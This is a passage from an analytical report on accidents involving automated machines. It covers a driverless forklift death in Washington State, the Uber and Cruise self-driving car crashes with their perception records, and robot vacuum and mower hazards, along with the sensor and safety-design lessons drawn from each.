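| Limit the force of the arm and gripper | Reduces the injury | Same |

The last two measures work whichever account is right. Mitchell proposes a simple infrared beam, or a camera that disables the arm when something enters the play area. Chess suits this kind of protection unusually well because the players take turns, so the arm never needs to be over a board at the same time as its opponent's hand. A standard form of this protection is the safety-rated monitored stop, which *ANNIE* (2025), a paper on robot safety, describes as requiring strict separation between hazardous tools and the human workspace while the robot operates.

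With three opponents, a single beam around the whole table would halt the arm whenever any child touched a piece. Each board would therefore need its own zone, where a hand would stop the arm only if the arm was at that board or moving toward it. Even then the robot would play more slowly, which matters in a show where it plays against the clock. It had already lost one game on time in June 2010.

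Limiting the force would have cost much less. A chess piece weighs only tens of grams, so the arm can be weak and slow, and the gripper can hold a piece with far too little force to break a bone. *Robotska sodelovalna aplikacija za igranje šaha* (Reshkov, Kmecl and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess robot built along these lines at the University of Ljubljana. It has a collaborative arm, a type made to work near people, along with soft fingers, an electronic board and a chess clock.

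Stopping the arm is not enough to free a caught finger, because many grippers stay closed when the power fails so that they don't drop what they are carrying. A chess robot's gripper can safely open instead, since the worst result is a dropped piece. Supervisors also need a quick way to open the gripper by hand, which the tablet's buttons evidently did not provide in Moscow.

Chess robots have since become a consumer product. heise online's *Chess robot SenseRobot moves real pieces* describes a camera-guided arm with a small gripper for home use, with a children's version planned for 2026. A child playing against one may have no adult nearby to pull the gripper open.

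## The driverless forklift death in Washington State, 2015

On 9 December 2015, the raised forks of a driverless forklift came down on a 45-year-old man at a water bottling plant in Washington State and killed him. The disappearance of a strip of plastic probably started the forklift, whereas the robot in Goseong probably started because a box appeared.

The main account is *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a short report from the state's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme, which investigates deaths at work and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. The report describes the man as a warehouse dock coordinator who had worked at the plant for about a year. Washington FACE's earlier *2015 Washington State Work-Related Fatalities Report* (2016), which covers the death in a single line, calls him a mechanic. The later description is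 probably right, since the programme compiled the earlier list less than two months after the death and marked it as preliminary.

### Steering and stopping

The plant used driverless forklifts, known as laser guided vehicles, to move pallets of bottled water. They navigated using lasers on the vehicles and reflectors around the warehouse. In a typical system of this kind, a rotating laser beam bounces off the reflectors, and the vehicle's computer calculates the vehicle's position from the reflectors' directions and a stored map of their locations. This calculation does not detect people, so a vehicle could follow its route correctly and still hit someone standing in its path.

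Separate safety sensors detected objects or workers in the vehicle's path. When something entered their detection field, the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle. The investigators do not describe the field's shape, but they say the man was outside it.

A sensor field that covers the path ahead fits the American safety standard of the time. The trade magazine MH&L's *Death by AGV is a Tragic Surprise* quotes the 2012 edition, which required automated guided vehicles (AGVs), including driverless forklifts, to stop before hitting an obstruction sensed ahead of them "in the main direction of travel". But a forklift's forks also move up and down, and a sensor aimed along the route may not cover the space beneath them.

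### Starting again

The forklifts at the bottling plant restarted on their own as soon as someone removed an obstruction. *Industrial trucks* (2023), a standard for driverless trucks from the international standards body ISO, calls this automatic restart, the "resumption of the truck operation without outside input" once the conditions that stopped the truck have cleared.

After an emergency stop, the vehicle stayed still until someone reset it by hand. The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing any obstacle. The slideshow version of *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* shows a stop button and a rope pull on one side of the vehicle and notes an identical set on the other.

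Automatic restart is useful in a warehouse because many obstacles are people or other vehicles that soon move on. If someone crosses an aisle, the forklift can wait and then continue without anyone walking over to reset it. A clear field is good evidence that the vehicle can drive forward without hitting anything, but not that the forks can come down safely, unless the field includes the space under them.

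Later rules for automatic restart also focus on driving. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from a German testing company, explains that the 2020 standard allowed automatic restart without person detection only if the truck had more than 500 millimetres of clearance on at least one side or ahead of it, and a risk assessment found the arrangement acceptable. That clearance gives a person room to step out of the way of a moving truck, but does little to protect someone kneeling under its forks.

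### The probable sequence

The investigators believe that the accident happened roughly like this:

1. A long strip of plastic wrap tore off a pallet, stuck to the forks and hung down into the detection field. Workers called these strips "stringers".
2. The safety sensors registered the strip as an obstacle. The vehicle stopped with its forks raised, and the alarm sounded.
3. The man bent or knelt under the forks to reach the plastic, without triggering an emergency stop. His body was outside the detection field.
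4. He removed the strip, and the sensors registered the field as clear.
5. The vehicle resumed its task. The forks came down and crushed him against its wheel cover.

The report mentions no witness to these events. Another worker heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw the man slumped over the vehicle. The vehicle then started moving again, and the worker hurried over and triggered the emergency stop. The man had severe injuries to his chest and jaw, and he was pronounced dead at a hospital.

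The second movement is important evidence because someone saw it. The vehicle moved with an injured man lying on it, so its sensors either did not detect him there or did not keep it still. This doesn't prove how he came to be there. The investigators also don't explain why the vehicle had paused. It may have finished lowering its forks, or his arm may have fallen into the detection field and stopped it again.

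His hand may also have entered the field when he reached for the plastic. If it did, the vehicle would have stayed still until he drew it back, then restarted. He could also have pulled the strip down from the forks without putting a hand in the field. A vehicle record of sensor signals and fork movements might show which happened, but the investigators do not mention one.

They published the report almost two and a half years after the death, but still described their data as preliminary and said the account was not a final determination of the cause. The restart rule and the witness's account are therefore more certain than the details of how the man reached the plastic. Even so, the sequence explains the alarm, the position of the body and the movement of the forks without assuming that any part of the vehicle broke.

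### A stop for plastic, but not for a man

The forklift stopped for a piece of plastic and then moved while a man was beneath it. Its sensors detected obstacles in one zone and gave no information about people elsewhere. The accident therefore differs from the popular story, in which a robot detects a person and treats him as an object.

If the investigators are right, both sensor readings were correct, first that something was in the field and then that the field was clear. The man was in a blind zone, and removing the plastic caused the forklift to restart automatically. The worker who cleaned the reflector in OSHA's case set off his robot in a similar way, by removing what was keeping it still.

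A camera that covered the same field and could distinguish plastic from people would still not have detected a man outside that field. The camera might have saved him indirectly, because a vehicle that ignored the strip would have driven on without sounding an alarm, and he would have had no reason to go under the forks. But a forklift programmed to ignore plastic could also ignore a worker in a plastic apron, which would be a wrong class failure.

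The committee that wrote the American standard did consider how well sensors detect human shapes. *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles*, by Bostelman, Hong and Eastman, lists among the committee's open questions whether to add a human-shaped test piece to the three it already had. Such a test could reveal a sensor that misses a person in the vehicle's path, but not the danger under the forks unless the testers put the test piece there.

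Protection against broken parts would not have been enough either. MH&L gives the standard's definition of fail-safe as a design in which no single failure can cause an unsafe condition. A member of the Industrial Truck Association told the magazine that a truck designed this way should stay still even if someone disconnects its optical sensing. The sensors in Washington were apparently connected and working, but one missed button press left the man unprotected.

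MH&L's *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012) describes an earlier death, in 2012, at a Kraft warehouse in Granite City, Illinois. Colleagues found a worker who oversaw the warehouse's automated vehicles pinned between a laser-guided vehicle and a metal rack. The article quotes an OSHA spokesman as saying, "We have not had this type of event before." The magazine's articles do not establish what that vehicle's sensors detected, so this death and the one in Washington may have had different causes. The articles do suggest that being familiar with the machines gives workers little protection.

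### How frequent alarms change behaviour

Other employees told the Washington investigators that stringers frequently triggered the alarms. Engineers often call these nuisance alarms. The sensor detects something real but harmless, so people start to treat the alarm as a chore.

The forklift's design encouraged workers to take a shortcut, because pulling the plastic away was enough to end the alarm and make the vehicle resume work. The manual required a worker to trigger the emergency stop first and reset the vehicle afterward, which took longer and had the same visible result. The extra steps would seem pointless whenever he got clear of the forks before they moved.

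That experience can be misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker clears four strips a shift for 230 shifts a year, or 920 strips, and that skipping the emergency stop causes a serious accident once in 10,000 times. He has about a 91% chance of getting through the year unharmed, and will probably conclude that the shortcut is safe. But if ten workers do the same, there is about a 60% chance that at least one has a serious accident that year.

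A worker who has found plastic under the forks a hundred times will also expect plastic at the next alarm, and may not think about what the vehicle will do once the plastic is gone. People take similar risks with jammed machines. At a water bottling plant in Florida, a palletizer started up while a temporary worker was clearing a jam and left him permanently disabled, according to Food Engineering's *Recent accidents spur OSHA to launch new initiatives* (2015).

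It is not certain that such a habit killed the man in Washington. The investigators do not say how often his colleagues skipped the emergency stop, or whether anyone had taught him to use it. After the accident, the company trained its employees to use the emergency stop before clearing an obstacle, which suggests that they had not reliably done so before.

Claims Journal (2019), an insurance trade publication, reported imprecisely that the man had failed to cut power to the machine. The manual's instruction was to trigger an emergency stop, which he could have done with a button or a rope. Skipping that step looks careless, but the manufacturer was also relying on a manual emergency control for routine protection, and workers had to remember to use it every time they cleared an obstacle.

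### Training or redesign

The investigators recommended that employers include the manufacturer's safety requirements in their written procedures and train workers in the hazards specific to these vehicles. They also recommended that employers require workers to follow the procedures every time, and use refresher training and spot checks to make sure they do. State rules already required employers to keep people out from under the raised part of any powered industrial truck, loaded or empty, and a sticker on the forklift warned against working there.

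The company also introduced a long-handled snipping tool for removing plastic. This is a better remedy than another warning, because a worker who uses the tool can stay out from under the forks even if he forgets to press the emergency stop. However, workers still have to fetch the tool when using a bare hand would be quicker.

Changes to the vehicle or the pallets could have reduced this dependence on memory and patience. The next table compares those changes with the measures the investigators and the company chose. It assumes that the probable sequence of events is correct.

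| Measure | How it would have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train workers to trigger an emergency stop first | The forks would have stayed up until someone reset the vehicle | One lapse removes the protection |
| Use a long-handled tool | The man could have cut the plastic from beside the forks | A worker in a hurry may not fetch it |
| Require a manual restart after every obstacle stop | Removing the plastic would not have started the vehicle | Someone must reset the vehicle even after a person has merely walked past |
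| Add sensors under the forks | The vehicle could have detected him and kept the forks up | Pallets and loose plastic enter the same space and may cause needless stops |
| Wrap pallets so that the plastic does not tear | There would have been no strip to remove | Other obstacles would still bring people to the vehicle |

Manual restart looks like the strongest of these. The vehicle already had a manual reset after an emergency stop, so the manufacturer might have been able to extend it to obstacle stops. As a compromise, the vehicle could restart automatically only when the obstacle leaves within a few seconds, which would not require it to identify the obstacle. Someone crossing an aisle would then cause little delay, while a strip of plastic that hangs there until a worker arrives would require a reset.

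The reset button would have to be out of reach from under the forks, and whoever presses it would have to be able to see the space beneath the forks. Otherwise a colleague could restart the forklift without noticing a person there. A man was killed this way at the Ottogi factory in 2026, when staff restarted a robot without noticing that he was still inside.

Sensors under the forks would be harder to add. The forks have to come down close to the floor and go into pallets, so the sensors would need to allow those movements and still detect a person. If they stopped the vehicle for every hanging strip, they would cause more of the alarms that brought workers to the forks.

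The same investigators suggested technical remedies in other cases. Schoonover and colleagues recommend a radio-based proximity warning system, among other measures, for remote-controlled demolition machines, after two of these machines injured workers. In its report on a longshore worker crushed by a manned forklift in 2012, Washington FACE advised employers to consider an interlock that prevents the mast and forks from moving unless the operator is properly seated. A driverless forklift has no seated operator, so the closest equivalent would be a person outside who confirms that the space under the forks is empty. The recommendations in the bottling plant case were for employers, who cannot easily rewrite a manufacturer's control software but can ask for manual restart when they buy a vehicle.

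The 2023 edition of the ISO standard includes a clause headed "Avoidance of automatic restart" and covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Reaching under raised forks to remove plastic seems to qualify, since the forklift in Washington had a sticker warning against going there. But the edition does not apply to trucks built before its publication.

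## Two self-driving car crashes with published perception records, 2018 and 2023

A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a driverless taxi dragged another along a street in San Francisco in 2023. These crashes are included, though few people would call a car a robot, because both cars had classifiers and investigators published what the software had perceived, down to fractions of a second. Investigators rarely publish such records for factory or household robots, and none is public for Goseong, Moscow or the forklift death in Washington State.

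The Tempe record is the better of the two. It comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber supplied the software's data for the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and investigators checked the car's recorded movements against the Volvo's own recorders. The San Francisco record comes from the company that ran the taxi, Cruise (2024), which commissioned and published a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an engineering review by the consultancy Exponent. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the engineering review is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

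### Tempe: a pedestrian under three labels

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman, Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road where there was no pedestrian crossing. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died at the scene. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the car and take over in an emergency.

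The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, a type of laser scanner. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and tracked her until the crash, but never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the labels and predictions from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software predicted she would go |
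|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between nowhere and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
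| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The first label came from the radar and all the others from the lidar. The NTSB does not explain why the labels kept changing. Someone walking beside a bicycle has an unusual outline from the side, which may have contributed. "Bicycle" was at least partly right, but "vehicle" was wrong. This is the first accident in this report for which a published record shows a wrong class failure.

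### How a new label spoiled the prediction

The wrong label need not have led to her death, because a car can avoid an object without identifying it if the software correctly predicts where the object is going. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains why this software could not predict her path.

The software used an object's goal and tracking history to predict its path. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane got the goal of driving along that lane. The tracking history was the set of places where the sensors had already detected the object. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using this history and treated the object as new. Working out a speed and direction takes at least two positions, and straight after a change the software had only one, so it usually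 predicted that the object would stay where it was. An object labelled "other" never got a goal, and the software ignored it unless it was already in the car's path.

If a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the goal caused a different error. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane, so the software predicted that Herzberg would too, although she was walking across it. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would either stay still in another lane or travel along it, leaving the car's own lane clear. Her earlier positions would have shown a person moving steadily from left to right, but the software had discarded them. This was almost the reverse of an outdated state failure, because the software needed the old information.

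The label "pedestrian" would have helped, but less than one might expect, because the software gave pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could use only a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, and only while the label stayed the same. The NTSB writes at one point that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, but its fuller description of the design suggests that the missing crosswalk affected the prediction and not the label.

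Either way, the design did not properly account for people who cross in the middle of a block. Uber almost certainly knew that people did this. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The company also trained operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians.

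### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right around the unknown object. By 1.2 seconds, the object was fully in the car's lane and that plan no longer worked. Avoiding a collision now required braking harder than Uber allowed the software to brake. The limit was 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity.

Uber had programmed the car to hold back its braking for one second in such an emergency, a step it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the software would check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator would take over. But the car did not warn the operator when the second began.

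If the car could still avoid the crash, the software then braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car would therefore brake only gently if it recognised a hazard too late to avoid a crash. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB's speed figures allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. Uber also limited the build-up of braking to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed well over a second to reach full braking. If it had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at between 30 and 35 mph, assuming she was still in the way. With the build-up limit of 20 that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have achieved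 fairly little. The software lost much more time in the four seconds before the delay, when it had detected her but predicted that the lane would stay clear.

### The driver and the disabled factory brakes

The Volvo came from the factory with its own system for detecting pedestrians, warning the driver and braking automatically. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

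In a simulation by Volvo, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber's test car came with this braking system, which is much like a factory robot's independent safety system, but Uber had turned it off without fully replacing it.

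The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, according to records from a video service. She spent 34% of her driving time looking down towards where she had put it, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data show that she hadn't. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time.

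The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while probably impaired by drugs. This ranking is defensible, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. But the agency also concluded in the same report that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. On her previous lap, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road, and nothing happened. She may have wrongly concluded from such experience that looking away was safe, just as workers in Washington State may have concluded that they could safely clear plastic from the forklifts without pressing the emergency stop.

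Uber had made such lapses more likely and harder to catch. About five months before the crash, it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings.

### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The car again carried a second person, and a camera system chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds.

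After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard to lessen the impact of an unavoidable crash, and kept Volvo's system on after moving its own radar to another frequency. When Uber ran the crash data through the new software, it labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, using the crash that had prompted the changes. It also reported no rise in false alarms since removing the delay, but only at speeds up to 25 mph, and the Tempe car had been travelling at almost twice that speed.

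The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, require companies to submit safety assessments before testing automated cars on public roads. Submitting them was voluntary at the time. It also asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test and include in the application a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

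### San Francisco: tracked for half a minute, then lost

The second crash happened in central San Francisco at about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023. An empty Cruise self-driving taxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light while a woman was crossing ahead of them against her signal. She had passed through the taxi's lane when oncoming traffic made her stop in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

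Until the Nissan hit her, the taxi's software had no trouble labelling her, unlike the Uber car's. It had correctly labelled her a pedestrian 38 seconds before the taxi collided with her and had tracked her steadily since. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

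After the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi tracked her only intermittently, and it last labeled her correctly 0.3 seconds before reaching her. The taxi still braked because its sensors detected something in the road ahead, and its rule for braking did not depend on a label. It braked too late to avoid hitting her.

Analysts disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, replies in his independent analysis, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, that the taxi physically had enough time. Exponent's own figures support him. The taxi would have missed her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its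 lane. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, and a car at the taxi's speed needs little more than a second to stop. A person needs two or three seconds to react to something unexpected at night, so Exponent is probably right about human drivers, but software should be able to react faster.

Koopman also criticises the taxi for continuing to accelerate earlier, while the woman was crossing its lane. It did so because it predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

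### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

The taxi's software had a separate part for dealing with collisions. It decided whether the car should stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, based on who or what was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023).

The software estimated the point of impact from where it had last tracked the object. The woman was lying low and close to the car, where the bodywork hid all of her from the lidar except one leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

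A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one. The car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane and was already there, but the stored map misplaced the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car still had to move over. Exponent calls the misread impact the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor.

The taxi's systems registered a good deal more than that while it moved, as a timeline from Exponent's review shows.

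| Seconds after contact | What the car's systems registered | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A collision, wrongly placed at the side | Went on braking |
| 0.23 | An anti-lock braking event as the left front wheel ran over her | Went on braking |
| 1.78 | Standstill | Stopped for about a twentieth of a second |
| 1.83 | No new warning | Set off to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A loss of traction, because her body was resisting the movement | Kept going |
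| 5.8 | The left rear wheel turning out of step with the others | Began to stop |
| 8.8 | Standstill | Stayed put |

One of the side cameras also had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. A routine fault check ended the dragging when it detected a mismatch between the wheels. Koopman says the taxi might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The forklift in Washington State had likewise stopped because of a strip of plastic rather than the man beneath it.

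In Tempe, the harm came from labels that kept changing before the crash. In San Francisco, the label for the woman also became unreliable, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the taxi did after the crash, because its collision software treated everything except vehicles the way it treated pedestrians. The error that mattered was placing her at the taxi's side when they made contact, and steadier labels would not have kept the taxi still if it had still made that error. The taxi had tracked her to within a few feet of its bumper, so a program that kept her last known position could have flagged that she might be under the car.

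### When pulling over is the dangerous choice

After a failure or a crash, a self-driving car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman warns that the name is misleading, because it means only that the car has come to a stable stop, which is not necessarily the safest thing to do. Pulling over usually reduces risk, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block ambulances. Cruise had reason to avoid blocking the road, because San Francisco officials had already complained that its cars obstructed traffic and emergency crews.

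Those benefits assume that the space around and under the car is clear. After the car hits a person, someone may be trapped beneath it. Moving can then maim or kill them, while stopping unnecessarily blocks a lane for a few minutes, so staying still is the safer choice whenever there is any doubt. Exponent itself accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating.

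Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car's video and sound within about five seconds, but the software had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, so they had no chance to stop it. One later described the pedestrian being flung onto the bonnet and said the bumps were audible, and another said the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed the staff's permission to move at all.

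### What Cruise changed and what regulators found

The first news reports blamed only the taxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise's managers concentrated on correcting this, and the video that the company showed to journalists ended before the dragging. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the taxi had dragged the woman. Cruise staff did not mention the dragging in meetings with regulators that day. They played or tried to play the full video and relied on it to show what had happened, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly.

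California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country. Quinn Emanuel, which worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and had not interviewed the regulators, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. General Motors, which had largely let Cruise run itself, replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, according to Fortune (2024).

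In November Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. According to the recall report, the defect could recur whenever a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. NHTSA, which oversees such recalls, said that further movement after a crash can injure someone or cause another crash. Cruise reported that the car would have stayed still on 2 October if it had had the updated software.

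The update corrects how the software responds to this kind of impact, much as Uber's changes corrected how its software handled a changed label. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests two broader precautions, waiting for a remote operator's confirmation before moving after any crash with a pedestrian and keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is still in development. A safety driver did not prevent Elaine Herzberg's death, but requiring a remote operator's approval cannot fail in quite the same way, because the car stays where it is until someone answers.

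## Robot lawn mowers and vacuum cleaners in the home

In early 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a 52-year-old woman who was asleep on the floor of her home in Changwon, South Korea. According to CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015), the machine "mistook her hair for some filth". The death in Goseong eight years later was similarly blamed on a robot mistaking a person for a box, and this kind of explanation fits the vacuum cleaner no better than it fits that robot.

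### Hair on the floor

The woman, whom the report calls Mrs Ryu, had started the vacuum and then lain down on the hard floor for a nap, a common habit in South Korea. The pain woke her. She told the broadcaster MBC that she looked for the power switch but the machine kept running, so she phoned the emergency services from the floor. One of the four firefighters who came said so much hair had gone in that they could not take the vacuum apart without proper equipment. Mrs Ryu lost some hair but was not seriously injured.

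TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) dates the accident to 3 January. The caption of a fire service photograph gives 3 February, which fits better with news reports from the second week of February. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, first identified the machine as a Roomba, then added a statement from the Roomba's maker, iRobot, that the machine was not one of its models. The make and exact sensors are therefore unknown.

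A typical robot vacuum of that time had a switch behind its front bumper that closed when the machine hit something, and downward-facing sensors that detected drops such as stairs. Some models also had a sensor in the suction path that detected incoming dirt and kept the machine on a dirty patch for longer. A few strands of hair are too light to press the bumper and wouldn't trigger the drop sensors. If anything, a dirt sensor would have kept the machine there longer.

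This was most likely a case of absent sensing, since the vacuum had no means of detecting a person whose hair reached the brush before her head reached the bumper. A classifier might not have helped either. People buy vacuum cleaners partly to pick up hair, so the machine would have correctly labeled it "hair" and kept running. It needed to detect that the hair was attached to someone, and a brush motor that cuts out when something pulls back on it comes closer to doing that than a camera. The vacuum may have had such a cut-out, because TimesLIVE mentions that it stopped, though Crowe reports that it ran for more than a minute after catching her hair.

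### How a mower detects an obstacle

A robot mower works in much the same way but has blades to cut the grass. Many models stay on the lawn by detecting a signal from a boundary wire the owner lays around its edge. Newer ones use satellite positioning, cameras or lidar, and none of the nine models in Consumer Reports' *3 Best Robotic Lawn Mowers of 2026, Expert-Tested and Reviewed* needed a wire.

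Detecting the lawn and detecting a child on it are separate tasks for a robot mower. *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) describes two camera mowers that were supposed to mow whatever was green. They had trouble wherever the border of the lawn was too narrow, and one repeatedly headed for the neighbour's grass and was probably stopped only by the fence. A camera used to find the lawn is a process sensor. To detect obstacles, mowers rely on some combination of the following devices.

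| Device | What makes it react | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collision sensor | Something pushes against the mower's shell or bumper | Anything that passes under the edge or slides along in front |
| Motor-current detection | The wheel motors draw more current because something resists the mower | Anything that gives way easily |
| Lift or tilt sensor | The body of the mower rises or tips | Anything that goes underneath without raising it |
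| Ultrasonic sensor | An echo comes back from something ahead | Low or soft objects that return a weak echo |
| Camera with a classifier | The software recognises an object | Objects that it mislabels or that are too dark or too well hidden |

A robot mower's collision sensor reacts only on contact, when the shell is already against a person's foot. This does no harm if the blades sit far enough behind the edge and the mower stops or turns quickly. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) gives top speeds of 21 to 39 metres a minute for mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna. At those speeds a mower covers roughly 17 to 33 centimetres in half a second, which is enough to put a small foot well under the housing.

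A robot mower can't detect something under the edge of its shell until that thing lifts the machine. An adult's shoe and shin are tall enough to touch the shell, but a toddler's toes may go under it first. If a person is lying on the grass, their trunk will stop the mower, though an outstretched hand may not. Fingers pressed flat against the soil might be lower than the blades, but fingers holding a tuft of grass, or the toes of a crawling child, are at cutting height.

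Mower makers try to limit the harm the blades can do. Some mowers have light pivoting blades that fold back into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass, whereas others have heavy fixed blades that are always exposed. A skid plate under the blades can keep larger objects away from them.

### The model foot

IEC (2017), the international body for electrical standards, added a test with the model foot of a standing child to the second edition of its standard for robot mowers. CENELEC, its European counterpart, similarly introduced an extra foot test for children in the amendment *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A1:2018* (2018). National standards that conflicted with it could remain in force until January 2020. The keywords for CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A2:2020* (2020) include a test with the foot of a kneeling child, whose toes point backwards and lie closer to the ground.

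Sinuotek's *IEC 60335-2-107 Adult and Child Foot Probes for Robotic Lawn Mower*, a sales page for the model feet, outlines the procedure. The tester applies the foot to the mower's housing, and the mower passes if the foot cannot touch dangerous parts inside. On that description, passing shows that the housing keeps a foot of a certain size, held in a certain way, away from the blades. This protection is useful because it doesn't depend on any sensor. But the test does not show that the mower would detect a child, and it is a poor guide to whether a finger could reach the blades.

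Consumer organisations test robot mowers in situations closer to an accident. Consumer NZ's *How we test robot lawn mowers* (2025) describes putting a fake foot in the mower's path and marking down any machine that keeps moving and cutting. Consumer Reports also uses a simulated foot, and checks whether the mower stops when a person comes near and whether its blades stop when someone lifts the mower.

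In 2018 the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest tested eight robot mowers. All eight recognised a standing child as an obstacle, but two drove straight over the dummy feet of a crawling one, according to The Star (2018). The organisation tested eight models again in 2022. The Star's *Cutting edge robot mowers won't stop for toddler fingers, tests show* (2022) reports that a toddler whose arm, hand or fingers got in the way would more than likely be severely injured.

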